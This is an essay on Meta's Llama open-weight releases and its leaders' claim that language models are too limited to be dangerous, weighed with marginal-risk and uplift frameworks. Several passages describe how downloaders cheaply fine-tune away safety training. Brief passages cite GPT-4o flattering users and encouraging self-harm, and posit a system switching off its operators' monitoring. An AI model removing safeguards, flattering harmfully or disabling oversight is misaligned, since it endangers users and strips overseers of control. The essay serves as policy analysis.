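# Llama's Open Weights and the Claim That Language Models Are Not Dangerous

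## What does releasing a model's weights involve, and what is the limitation thesis?

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. Meta announced the first one in February 2023 and had reached Llama 4 by April 2025. While Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were keeping their newest models on their own servers, Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, and people have argued ever since about whether that was safe. Meta's defenders talked about the benefits of openness, but some also claimed that language models are too limited to do serious harm, so it matters little who holds a copy.

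### What a download hands over

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. After enough text, the weights hold everything the model can do. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) lists the first models at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

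A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and anyone can copy a file. The largest model in Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Meta also rounded the weights to one byte each so that the model could run on a single server.

Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website never touches that file. The company runs the model on its computers and sends back only the answer. Software developers get much the same arrangement through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the options into seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to full publication of weights, data and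 code. Llama 4 is at the fifth level, "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the weights but the data and training code stay private.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor, restrict and withdraw the model that it would have if it ran the model itself.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company with an API can check who its customers are, look for misuse and enforce its rules. Someone who has downloaded a model has no account for the company to close. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot trace a harmful use back to anyone. Nor can it rely on hidden marks in the output to show that a machine wrote it, because the user can strip them out. Some of these writers work at Z.AI, a Chinese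 company that publishes open-weight models itself, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate. Meta presented the developer's lack of access as a selling point, saying that people can run Llama 3.1 on their own machines "all without sharing data with Meta". That privacy is useful to a hospital with patient records, but also to a fraudster.

Open and closed models differ most in whether their developer can withdraw them. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them once they are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging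 Face, the main site for sharing models. If testers found something equally bad in that model, OpenAI could not withdraw the copies people already have. Hugging Face can delete a listing, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has stored. Fixes also reach only the people who choose to install them.

A model's safeguards come in two kinds. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are behaviours, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon, that the developer trains into the model by fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and remove these behaviours. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on how much access to give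 to which users, reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. It also reports that Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on entirely harmless data, so a downloader can weaken the safeguards without meaning to. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, but the developer of a closed model can shut such a service down.

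Researchers are trying to build safeguards that still work after people download a model, with modest results so far. One approach is "unlearning", which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best such methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at best make this laborious. Leaving dangerous material out of the training text looks more durable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times as well against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

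Large models are hard to run, which limits who can misuse their released weights. Meta conceded that the 405-billion-weight version of Llama is "challenging" for the average developer. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced wrongdoers. This limit does not apply to small models, which run on far cheaper machines.

### The Llama releases

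Four dates matter for the argument.

- 24 February 2023: LLaMA, as Meta then spelled it. Meta licensed it for noncommercial research and decided on applicants case by case, in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".
- 18 July 2023: Llama 2. Meta (2023) published the weights of both the basic model and the chat versions, free for research and for commercial use.
- 23 July 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta called "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page by a research group that tracks AI models, confirms the date and ranks the model second of the 67 it was tracking at the time. Epoch AI now ranks it 169th of 248.
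- 5 April 2025: Llama 4. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models for download, Scout and Maverick. Meta also previewed a much larger third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion weights, but did not release it because it was still in training.

Meta's restrictions on access to the first LLaMA held for about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March 2023 a file that let anyone download the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies soon spread through several AI communities. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Fortune (2023) noted that anyone could now alter the model and use it as they wished, and that Meta did not intend to change its open research practices.

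In June, members of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 without limiting access to researchers. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, so it had good commercial and scientific reasons to drop the application form. The leak had also shown that the form offered little protection.

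### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Meta described the first LLaMA as a contribution to "open science". Since Llama 2, it has called its models "open source", and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, has objected from the start.

Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of activity. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that the Llama 2 licence did both, because it restricted commercial use for some users and prohibited certain purposes. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported that companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models. Meta relaxed the rule on training other models when it released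 Llama 3.1, but Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objected that newer licences also excluded people in the European Union, and urged readers to press Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, for a change.

A second reason to call Llama "open-weight" rather than "open source" would hold even if Meta changed the licence. Meta publishes the weights and the code needed to run them but, as Bengio and colleagues note, not the code that trained them. Outsiders can run and alter Llama but cannot rebuild it, and nobody can read through billions of numbers to see what the model can do, as a programmer can read source code. This matters for safety because part of Meta's case relies on the record of open-source software, where outsiders find and fix faults. Outsiders can test an open-weight model, and Meta argued in 2023 that this would let a community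 of developers solve problems fast. But testing a model is different from reading code, and fixing one copy does not fix the others.

### The limitation thesis

Three people did most of the public arguing for Meta. Zuckerberg founded the company and runs it. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was its president of global affairs and main representative to governments until early 2025. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was its chief AI scientist until late 2025 and argued for the limitation thesis most forcefully.

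The limitation thesis is the claim that language models lack the abilities they would need to be seriously dangerous. Its defenders argue that if no copy of a model can do serious harm, it hardly matters that the developer cannot watch, withdraw or restrain the copies. People have meant at least four things by the thesis, and one can be true while another is false: that today's models are too weak, that they only repeat what is already public, that they will never reach human-level intelligence, or that they cannot act on their own.

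The word "seriously" limits the thesis to harm on a larger scale than the spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment listed in the senators' letter. A person can hold the thesis and still grant that Llama writes spam well. The dispute is about harms such as a deliberately started epidemic or an attack that shuts down a power grid.

### Five terms from the debate

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model, such as when a scammer has Llama write ten thousand personalized letters to pensioners. Bengio and colleagues call it "malicious use". Most of the argument over open weights is about misuse, because removing safeguards most directly helps people who want to cause harm.

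Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. For example, a system told to cut a company's computing bill might switch off the monitoring its operators use to supervise it. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for the extreme case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed ones do, and they promise to revise this judgment if the evidence changes. The omission fits a little awkwardly with the rest of their framework, since a developer who cannot recall a misbehaving model has one fewer way to respond.

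Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. If 10 in 100 beginners finish a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 finish it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is five percentage points. Researchers measure it by giving the model to one group and withholding it from a comparable one.

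Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk that would exist without it. If an equally able model is already free to download, a new one adds little, even if both are dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing misuse around this idea. They found that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They thought the risk was low in some cases, but did not conclude that it was low in general. One weakness of the measure, which Bengio and colleagues describe, is that small additions compound. If each of ten models is only slightly more able than the one before, a reviewer who compares each with its predecessor will approve all ten.

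A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a closed chatbot might use test results to argue that its filters catch dangerous requests and that staff ban the accounts that make them. That argument doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the stated use has to include anything people do with the model after removing its safeguards. The developer has to show what the model can do when someone tries to misuse it. OpenAI attempted this with gpt-oss by adversarially fine-tuning the models and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

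## What did Meta's leaders say when they defended releasing Llama?

After LLaMA leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Zuckerberg, in effect, that Meta had released it without a safety case. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In a letter of 6 June 2023, they wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before letting researchers download the model. They thought Meta should have expected the leak. Apart from some measurements of bias, they found little about testing in LLaMA's documentation, and much more in what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

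The senators' main example was a note in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. LLaMA writes it, but ChatGPT refuses. The senators added that people were already using LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers. This is weak evidence of harm, and all of it concerns familiar kinds of crime and nuisance. They did not mention weapons or extinction.

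They also acknowledged that open models let outsiders find and fix faults, and that closed ones could leave the field to a few large firms. But they thought a company could control a closed model better, "at least at this stage." They sent nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. In the sixth, they asked whether Meta had a policy on when to withhold a model, for example because it was highly capable at particular tasks.

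Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter. At a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The same month, he responded to the safety criticism at an internal meeting and on Lex Fridman's podcast. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* paraphrases him as pointing to "the still limited capabilities of the systems themselves" and to the much larger models of Google and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he also argued that Meta would have to reconsider if AI became superintelligent, but that until then openness was the best way to get feedback on safety.

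This defense relies on the claim that current models are too weak to be dangerous, and it doesn't answer the senators. A model doesn't have to be very capable to write the note from the fake son, and LLaMA had already written it.

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, made a more careful version of the argument to VentureBeat, based on marginal risk. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but pointed out that it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than models anyone could already download. A state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had also just released Falcon, which he considered better. He concluded that withholding LLaMA "wouldn't have made much difference" and that its release was not an unacceptable risk "in this instance".

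### The argument inside Meta

In 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told an audience at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, how the company had decided to release Llama 2. By his account, which French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* relays, Meta's leadership debated the question every week. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued "vehemently" for release, until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

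This is one man's recollection, three years later, of an argument he won, and it includes neither his opponents' names nor their reasons. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* gives more of the other side, though for the first LLaMA. When LeCun proposed opening that model, Meta's lawyers warned that doing so could bring more trouble from regulators, who might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries getting hold of the model. So somebody at Meta had thought about misuse before the leak, at least as a concern regulators might raise. GZERO Media attributes Zuckerberg's decision to an urgent need to attract talent, attention and investors, none of which bears on how dangerous the model was.

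LeCun's recollections don't fully fit together. According to Futurism, he told the Financial Times that he agreed to develop a language model for Zuckerberg only if it would be open source and free. If Meta had accepted that condition, it is hard to see why its leaders were still debating Llama 2 every week. He also told the Senate in 2023 that the first LLaMA "was not made open source". Perhaps he thought releasing the first model to researchers was open enough, or perhaps he remembers the condition as firmer than it was.

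Meta had reason to hesitate before releasing Llama. According to Fast Company Middle East, it released a chatbot called Galactica in November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and withdrew it after three days because it produced nonsense. The magazine also reports that LeCun acknowledged a risk of abuse in giving Llama 2 away.

### Clegg on the BBC, 19 July 2023

The day after Meta released Llama 2, Clegg defended the release on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. He said the warnings about AI and human survival concerned models that did not yet exist, which could think for themselves and reproduce themselves. He said Meta's models were far short of that, and The Independent's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* quotes him as saying that "in many ways they're quite stupid".

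Taylor's *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’* (2023) quotes Clegg's reasons at greater length. He described the models as "vast textual databases" that work like enormous auto-fill tools, guessing the next word in response to a prompt. He said they had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". He did not distinguish this claim, that the models lack autonomy, from the claim that they are weak.

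Dame Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the British government's AI review, had objected that nobody could regulate Meta's model and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole" and said firms were already releasing open models all the time.

He was right that Hall's comparison was exaggerated, since nobody could have built a weapon of mass destruction from a copy of Llama 2. But he did not address her objection by talking about autonomy, because a template needs no intelligence to be dangerous in the hands of the person who follows it. His point that other firms were already doing it is an argument about marginal risk, but a weaker one than Manning's, since he did not say how good the other models were. In the remarks The Independent and Taylor quote, he also did not respond to Hall's complaint that Meta could not control the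 model after release, which was literally true.

As evidence of safety, Clegg cited several months of "stress-testing" by 350 people for Meta, and he claimed that Llama 2 was safer than any other open language model. The testing was worth doing, since a "quite stupid" model can still produce hate speech or fraudulent letters. But the comparison depended partly on refusals that Meta had trained into the chat version, and anyone who downloaded it could remove them cheaply.

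### LeCun before the Senate, 19 September 2023

Two months after the Llama 2 release, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence questioned LeCun about AI and national security. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that language models had surprised him by how well they worked but had "limited abilities to reason", and that even the most powerful AI was "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He added that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could do.

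LeCun argued separately that openness lets outsiders find flaws, speeds up progress, widens access and keeps the United States ahead of its rivals. He added, "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced," but gave no rule for deciding which ones should stay closed. He did not cite the models' poor reasoning as a reason for releasing them.

The hearing transcript, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers Llama in much more detail than LeCun's statement does. Mark Warner, the chairman, asked how Meta could widen access and still keep guardrails. LeCun replied that the AI systems released so far were "basic infrastructure", like the software that runs the internet, and were not particularly useful until someone adapted them to a task. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist on the same panel, accepted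 the comparison for things like internet protocols but was less convinced that it applied to specific, powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company runs the model and sets rules for its use.

Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety team, or any developer's, could tell if releasing a system was a good idea. LeCun answered by describing what Meta had done, including restricting access to the first LLaMA, but did not mention in that answer that the restrictions had failed within days. He also said that people had been able to download other language models for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far".

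For Llama 2 he listed more precautions. Meta removed the most toxic material from the training text. A group separate from the developers spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce dangerous output, and Meta fine-tuned it to fix the problems they found. Meta also gave the model to hackers at the DEF CON security conference and offered rewards for reporting weaknesses. DEF CON took place in August 2023, after Meta had released the weights, so the hackers' findings could not have influenced that decision.

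Warner later said that if Meta had tested the original Facebook the same way, it would have seen a product that brought people together and missed the harm to mental health and the foreign propaganda. This is a fair objection to relying on tests before release, and it also weakens the argument that three years had passed quietly. The models released in those years were less capable than Llama 2 and had far fewer users.

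When James Lankford asked about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, LeCun said Meta did not operate in China, but that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it to customers outside China. He did not seem to know much more about the arrangement.

When Jon Ossoff asked LeCun what he was proposing, LeCun said governments should neither require open release nor regulate it "out of existence", and that the way to make the basic technology safe was to open it. He then imagined AI of human-level intelligence, perhaps a decade or two away, through which people would get nearly all their information. Such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous", he said. So he was arguing for opening a system with none of the weaknesses of present models. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that some models should stay closed, unless he meant only products built on top of the basic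 systems.

Near the end, LeCun said that language models were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of reasoning", a stronger claim than the "limited abilities" in his written statement. He was warning the senators that the models were too unreliable to use for defence. He also called it "a mistake to extrapolate" from the limits of current systems, and expected AI that could plan within about a decade. Benjamin Jensen, a strategist who teaches at the Marine Corps University, disagreed about current models. He said that even basic ones could already help with critical parts of military planning, because much of it consists of retrieving knowledge and talking a problem through.

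### LeCun in early 2024

In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, LeCun made his most direct argument that the weakness of current models justified releasing them openly. At the time, Llama 2 was Meta's latest model and Llama 3 was still in training. The interviewer asked what made him sure that releasing powerful tools would not help people who wanted to misuse them.

He cited a new study by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether current models made it easier to plan a biological attack. In his summary, they did not, because "current systems are really not that smart". He said they learn from public data, cannot invent anything new, and more or less repeat what they have read, "which means you can get it from Google". He added that people were calling for regulation because they thought language models would be very dangerous, and "that is just not true". He used two claims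 against the fear of misuse, that current models are weak and that they provide no new knowledge.

He then said, "Now, future systems are a different story." For those, he said, society would have to weigh the risks against the benefits. He favoured opening AI as widely as possible so that well-meaning people stayed ahead of the others, with "my good AI against your bad AI". Earlier in the interview, when asked whether open release would still be appropriate as AI approached human level, he had answered that "the first-order answer is yes". So he gave the weakness of current models as a reason not to worry yet, but his support for open release did not depend on it.

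He made a separate argument against the fear of extinction, which he called "preposterous." He said that intelligent systems do not automatically want to dominate anyone and that people would set their goals. That argument would apply however intelligent the systems were.

LeCun also told TIME why he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he explained his reasoning in more detail on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By his calculation, a large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in more than 1,000 trillion bytes, some fifty times as much as the model gets from text. He concludes that people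 learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and that a system that only predicts words will lack that knowledge.

Both interviewers objected that text is compressed and holds knowledge that a toddler's eyesight does not. LeCun told TIME that most human knowledge never gets into text. His claim that language models are a dead end concerns how far the technology can go, and he did not use it to justify releasing Llama. In the podcast he defended open models by saying that putting AI in the hands of a few companies was "a much bigger danger than everything else".

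### Zuckerberg's essay, 23 July 2024

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In 2023 he had pointed to bigger models elsewhere, but he could no longer do so because Meta was presenting this one as a match for the best. He divided the possible harms into unintentional ones, such as bad medical advice, and intentional ones, in which somebody uses a model to do damage. He expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine them.

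On intentional harm, Zuckerberg argued that because these models learn from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what Google or another search engine quickly turns up. LeCun had made nearly the same comparison to TIME six months earlier, but he said flatly that models add nothing, while Zuckerberg proposed a test that a model could fail.

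This is the best statement of the position that Meta's leaders produced in these two years. It is essentially the idea of uplift, and it requires evidence about a particular model. Its weak point is the reason Zuckerberg gave for it, that a model has read only public text. Such a model might still find the right pages faster, explain them to a beginner or combine them in ways no single page does. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he said that individuals might one day use AI to work out entirely new harms from public information. His answer to that risk was a balance of power, in which larger institutions with more computing power would use AI to hold wrongdoers in check.

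### The house cat

LeCun made his best-known remark about the weakness of AI in reply to a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, not in defense of releasing Llama. In May 2024 the researcher wrote that the world urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that first "we need to have the beginning of a hint" of how to design something smarter than a house cat.

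He used the cat comparison again in the Wall Street Journal in October 2024, and Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reproduces long extracts. He said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that today's most advanced AI, including Meta's, has none of these. In his view, models can appear to reason because they remember so much, "when in fact they're merely regurgitating information". He said human-level AI could take decades and would need a different approach.

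Yann LeCun was calling the worry that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." Slashdot's headline shortens this to "AI threats", which suggests he had also dismissed fraud and bioweapons. His comparison of AI to a cat would be a poor argument about those risks, because a model less intelligent than a cat could still write phishing emails in many languages.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the Journal that he hoped LeCun was right but did not think the public's protection should be left to competition between companies.

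Two months later Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president for generative AI, defended open models at a Fortune conference without mentioning their limits. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where "we enclose AI and have an API for intelligence". He argued that AI would progress only if developers worked in the open.

### Which statements defended a release

| Date | Speaker and setting | Release at issue | What the speaker used the models' limits for | Present models only? |
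|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Zuckerberg, internal meeting and podcast | LLaMA | Defending the release | Yes |
| 19 July 2023 | Clegg, BBC radio | Llama 2 | Answering fears of extinction while defending the release | Yes |
| 19 September 2023 | LeCun, Senate hearing | LLaMA and Llama 2 | Warning against military use | Yes |
| 26 January 2024 | LeCun, TIME | Llama 2 | Defending open release against fears of misuse | Yes |
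| March 2024 | LeCun, Fridman's podcast | None | Arguing that language models won't reach human-level intelligence | No |
| 23 July 2024 | Zuckerberg, essay | Llama 3.1 | Setting a test for misuse | Yes |
| May and October 2024 | LeCun, X and Wall Street Journal | None | Answering fears of extinction | Partly |

Zuckerberg in 2023 and LeCun in TIME argued most clearly that models could be released openly because they were weak. Clegg made the same argument, but mostly in response to a fear of machines acting on their own, which was not Hall's fear. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg still compared the models with public information, but he did not say what that comparison would show for a later model.

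When Meta's leaders defended a release, they were talking about the models of the time. Zuckerberg made an exception for superintelligence, Clegg for models that did not yet exist, and LeCun for "future systems". LeCun did claim, without a time limit, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but he used this to argue about where research should go and whether extinction was a serious worry. Critics who attribute to Meta the view that language models will always be harmless, and that it can therefore release any of them, are combining two arguments that its leaders mostly kept separate. The leaders made the arguments easy to confuse by moving between fears of misuse and fears of extinction, often within one interview, and by describing the models with words like "stupid", which seem to dismiss both fears.

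## Does it follow from a model's limits that its weights are safe to release?

Meta's leaders never set out their argument step by step. Pieced together, mostly from what Zuckerberg said in 2023 and what LeCun told TIME, it runs roughly like this:

1. Language models lack certain abilities. They reason poorly, invent nothing new and have no aims of their own.
2. Nobody can do serious harm with a model that lacks those abilities.
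3. So nobody can do serious harm with a copy of a language model.
4. If nobody can do serious harm with a copy, it doesn't matter that the developer cannot watch, restrain or withdraw the copies.
5. So it is safe to publish a language model's weights.

Anyone who accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 has to accept the conclusion. Step 4 seems right, although critics sometimes write as though a release were dangerous just because nobody can undo it. The writer and film producer Jonathan Taplin objected in The Hill's *Move fast and break things?* that Meta can neither take its models back nor see what people do with them. That is true, but it only shows that a mistake would be permanent, and a permanent copy of Llama can't do serious harm if Llama itself can't.

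Step 2 is much weaker, because a person misusing a model can supply whatever the model lacks. A fraudster, for example, already has a goal and a plan, and only needs the model to write the letters. Meta's leaders hardly argued for step 2, apart from LeCun's appeal to the RAND study. Their examples of the child who fills the dishwasher, the optic nerve and the house cat all support step 1.

Someone could make step 2 true by defining "those abilities" as whatever serious harm requires, but step 1 would then be much harder to prove. A model's inability to clear a table would no longer show that it lacks those abilities.

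### Four claims under one name

Whether step 2 holds depends on which limit the speaker has in mind. The limitation thesis covers four, and they rule out different harms.

| Claim, if true | Does it rule out serious misuse? | Does it rule out loss of control? | Does it rule out a takeover by superhuman AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-weakness: today's models are too weak to do serious harm | Yes, for today's models | Yes, for today's models | Only for now |
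| No-new-knowledge: language models only return what is already public | Mostly | No | Unclear |
| Dead-end: language models will never reach human-level intelligence | No | No | Yes, unless another kind of AI gets there |
| No-autonomy: language models cannot act or pursue aims on their own | No | Yes | Yes, unless another kind of AI gets there |

The claim that current models are too weak to be dangerous would help a defender of open release most, since it covers every kind of harm. But it nearly restates the conclusion that the weights are safe to release. Establishing it requires testing the particular model, and it may not hold for the next one.

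The dead-end claim has little bearing on misuse. Even if LeCun is right that a system trained on text will never match a person's general intelligence, it could still be very good at the one task an attacker needs. If he is wrong and some enormous future model does reach human level, that would not show what anyone could do with the first LLaMA. LeCun expects a different kind of AI to reach human level eventually, so even on his view the dead-end claim only settles which kind of AI people should worry about.

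If a model has no autonomy, that rules out loss of control but not misuse, because in misuse a person decides what to do. Zuckerberg made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024. He said Meta had worked to stop Llama 2 from helping people commit violent acts, but that this didn't mean the model was an autonomous or intelligent agent. He said it had simply "learned a lot about the world" and could answer questions that Meta thought it shouldn't. Nine months earlier, Clegg had used the lack of autonomy to reassure the public about Llama 2.

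The claim that models add no new knowledge bears directly on misuse, because it concerns what an attacker can do with the model that he couldn't do without it. But the claim is ambiguous. LeCun's remark to TIME about Google was about where the information is, which is a separate question from whether a model helps an attacker.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, accepted that the models of the day were like Google search. But he asked Zuckerberg about a model that could look at someone's Petri dish, explain why the smallpox sample hadn't grown and suggest what to change. Every fact in that explanation might be public. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a forum post, answers the common objection that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar whatever he does with a language model. It argues that capability is better thought of as the time and effort a task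 takes than as something a person has or lacks. An attack that takes a team five years and one that takes a beginner five months are both possible with public information, but far more people could manage the second.

### Measuring a release against what people already have

The no-new-knowledge claim is really a claim about marginal risk. By January 2025 there was broad agreement that people should judge open releases in these terms, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The fullest account of how to do it for open models is still the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, which breaks the assessment of each kind of misuse into six steps:

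1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
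6. State what the assessment assumes and what remains uncertain.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but the studies don't show on their own that open models make things worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because attackers had such tools long before language models, defenders can use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image generators let people with no skill produce them, and fine-tuned versions can depict a particular person.

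That second case involves the kind of harassment that the limitation thesis leaves aside, so it doesn't refute the thesis. But it does show that a model's general intelligence may matter little to how much harm it can do. People don't generally think image generators can plan or reason, yet Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added harm in the image case.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it has no way of weighing the benefits of a release against the added risk, so it can't by itself settle whether to publish. They also acknowledge that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of and leaves out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. The 25 co-authors include Joelle Pineau of Meta and people from Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. All three organisations had an interest in open release, but the image case shows that the framework can also produce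 evidence against open release.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows what the argument needs to establish:

Added harm = number of would-be attackers × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people want to start an epidemic. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding with the tools they already have, and a 2 in 100,000 chance with the model. Each success kills 100,000 people.

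Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 10,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.1, which means 10,000 expected deaths. With the model, it is 0.2, which means 20,000 expected deaths, so the release adds 10,000. If the model doesn't change the attackers' chances of success, the release adds no expected deaths, no matter how many attackers there are or how deadly the disease is.

LeCun's remark that models are less intelligent than a cat doesn't settle how much a model changes the chance of an attack. An attacker already has the memory, foresight and grasp of the physical world that LeCun found missing in models, and may only need someone to explain a technical paper. So the remark could be true whether the chance with the model is 1, 2 or 50 in 100,000. Equally, a brilliant model might not change the chance at all if attackers are stopped by a lack of materials.

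If attackers succeed no more often with a model than with a search engine, releasing its weights adds no risk. A model that is "no better than a search engine" in this sense is therefore safe to release. This makes Zuckerberg's comparison with Google in his 2024 essay a better test than comparing a model's intelligence with a cat's.

LeCun told senators in 2023 that the harm from open models had not materialized. In the invented example, a few years without a successful attack would be only slight evidence that the model is harmless. The chance that none of the 10,000 attackers succeeds is about 90 per cent without the model and about 82 per cent with it, so the most likely outcome after the release is that nothing happens, even though the release has doubled the expected deaths.

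The record would be much more informative for more common crimes. If 10,000 fraudsters each had a one in ten chance of success and a model doubled that chance, the police would notice the increase.

The formula is simpler than the real problem. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate four quantities for attackers with little or no AI: how many people attempt the attack, how often each one tries, how likely they are to get through each stage, and how much damage a success does. They then ask how a model would change each one. A model could do harm without changing the chance of success, by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose 5,000 more would-be attackers join the 10,000 because they wrongly believe the model will help. Their chances are still 1 in 100,000, but the release has added 5,000 expected deaths.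 A laboratory test of uplift wouldn't detect this, because the researchers choose how many people take part.

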